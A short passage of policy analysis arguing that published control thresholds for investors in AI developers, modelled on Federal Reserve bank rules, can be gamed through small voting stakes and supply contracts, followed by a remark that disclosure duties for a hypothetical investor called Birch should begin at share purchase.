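Published thresholds also show investors what to avoid. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2020), many investors in banks structure their stakes so that the Federal Reserve won't find that they control the bank. An investor in an AI developer could similarly hold 4.9% of the votes and exert its influence through a supply contract. Officials would need a general power, like the Federal Reserve's, to find control based on other facts, but using it would bring back some of the uncertainty the thresholds were meant to remove.

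Alder's 90-day run could also finish before anyone decided who controlled the company, if Birch had 30 days to respond and then asked for a hearing. The duty to disclose should therefore begin when Birch buys its shares and continue during any dispute.
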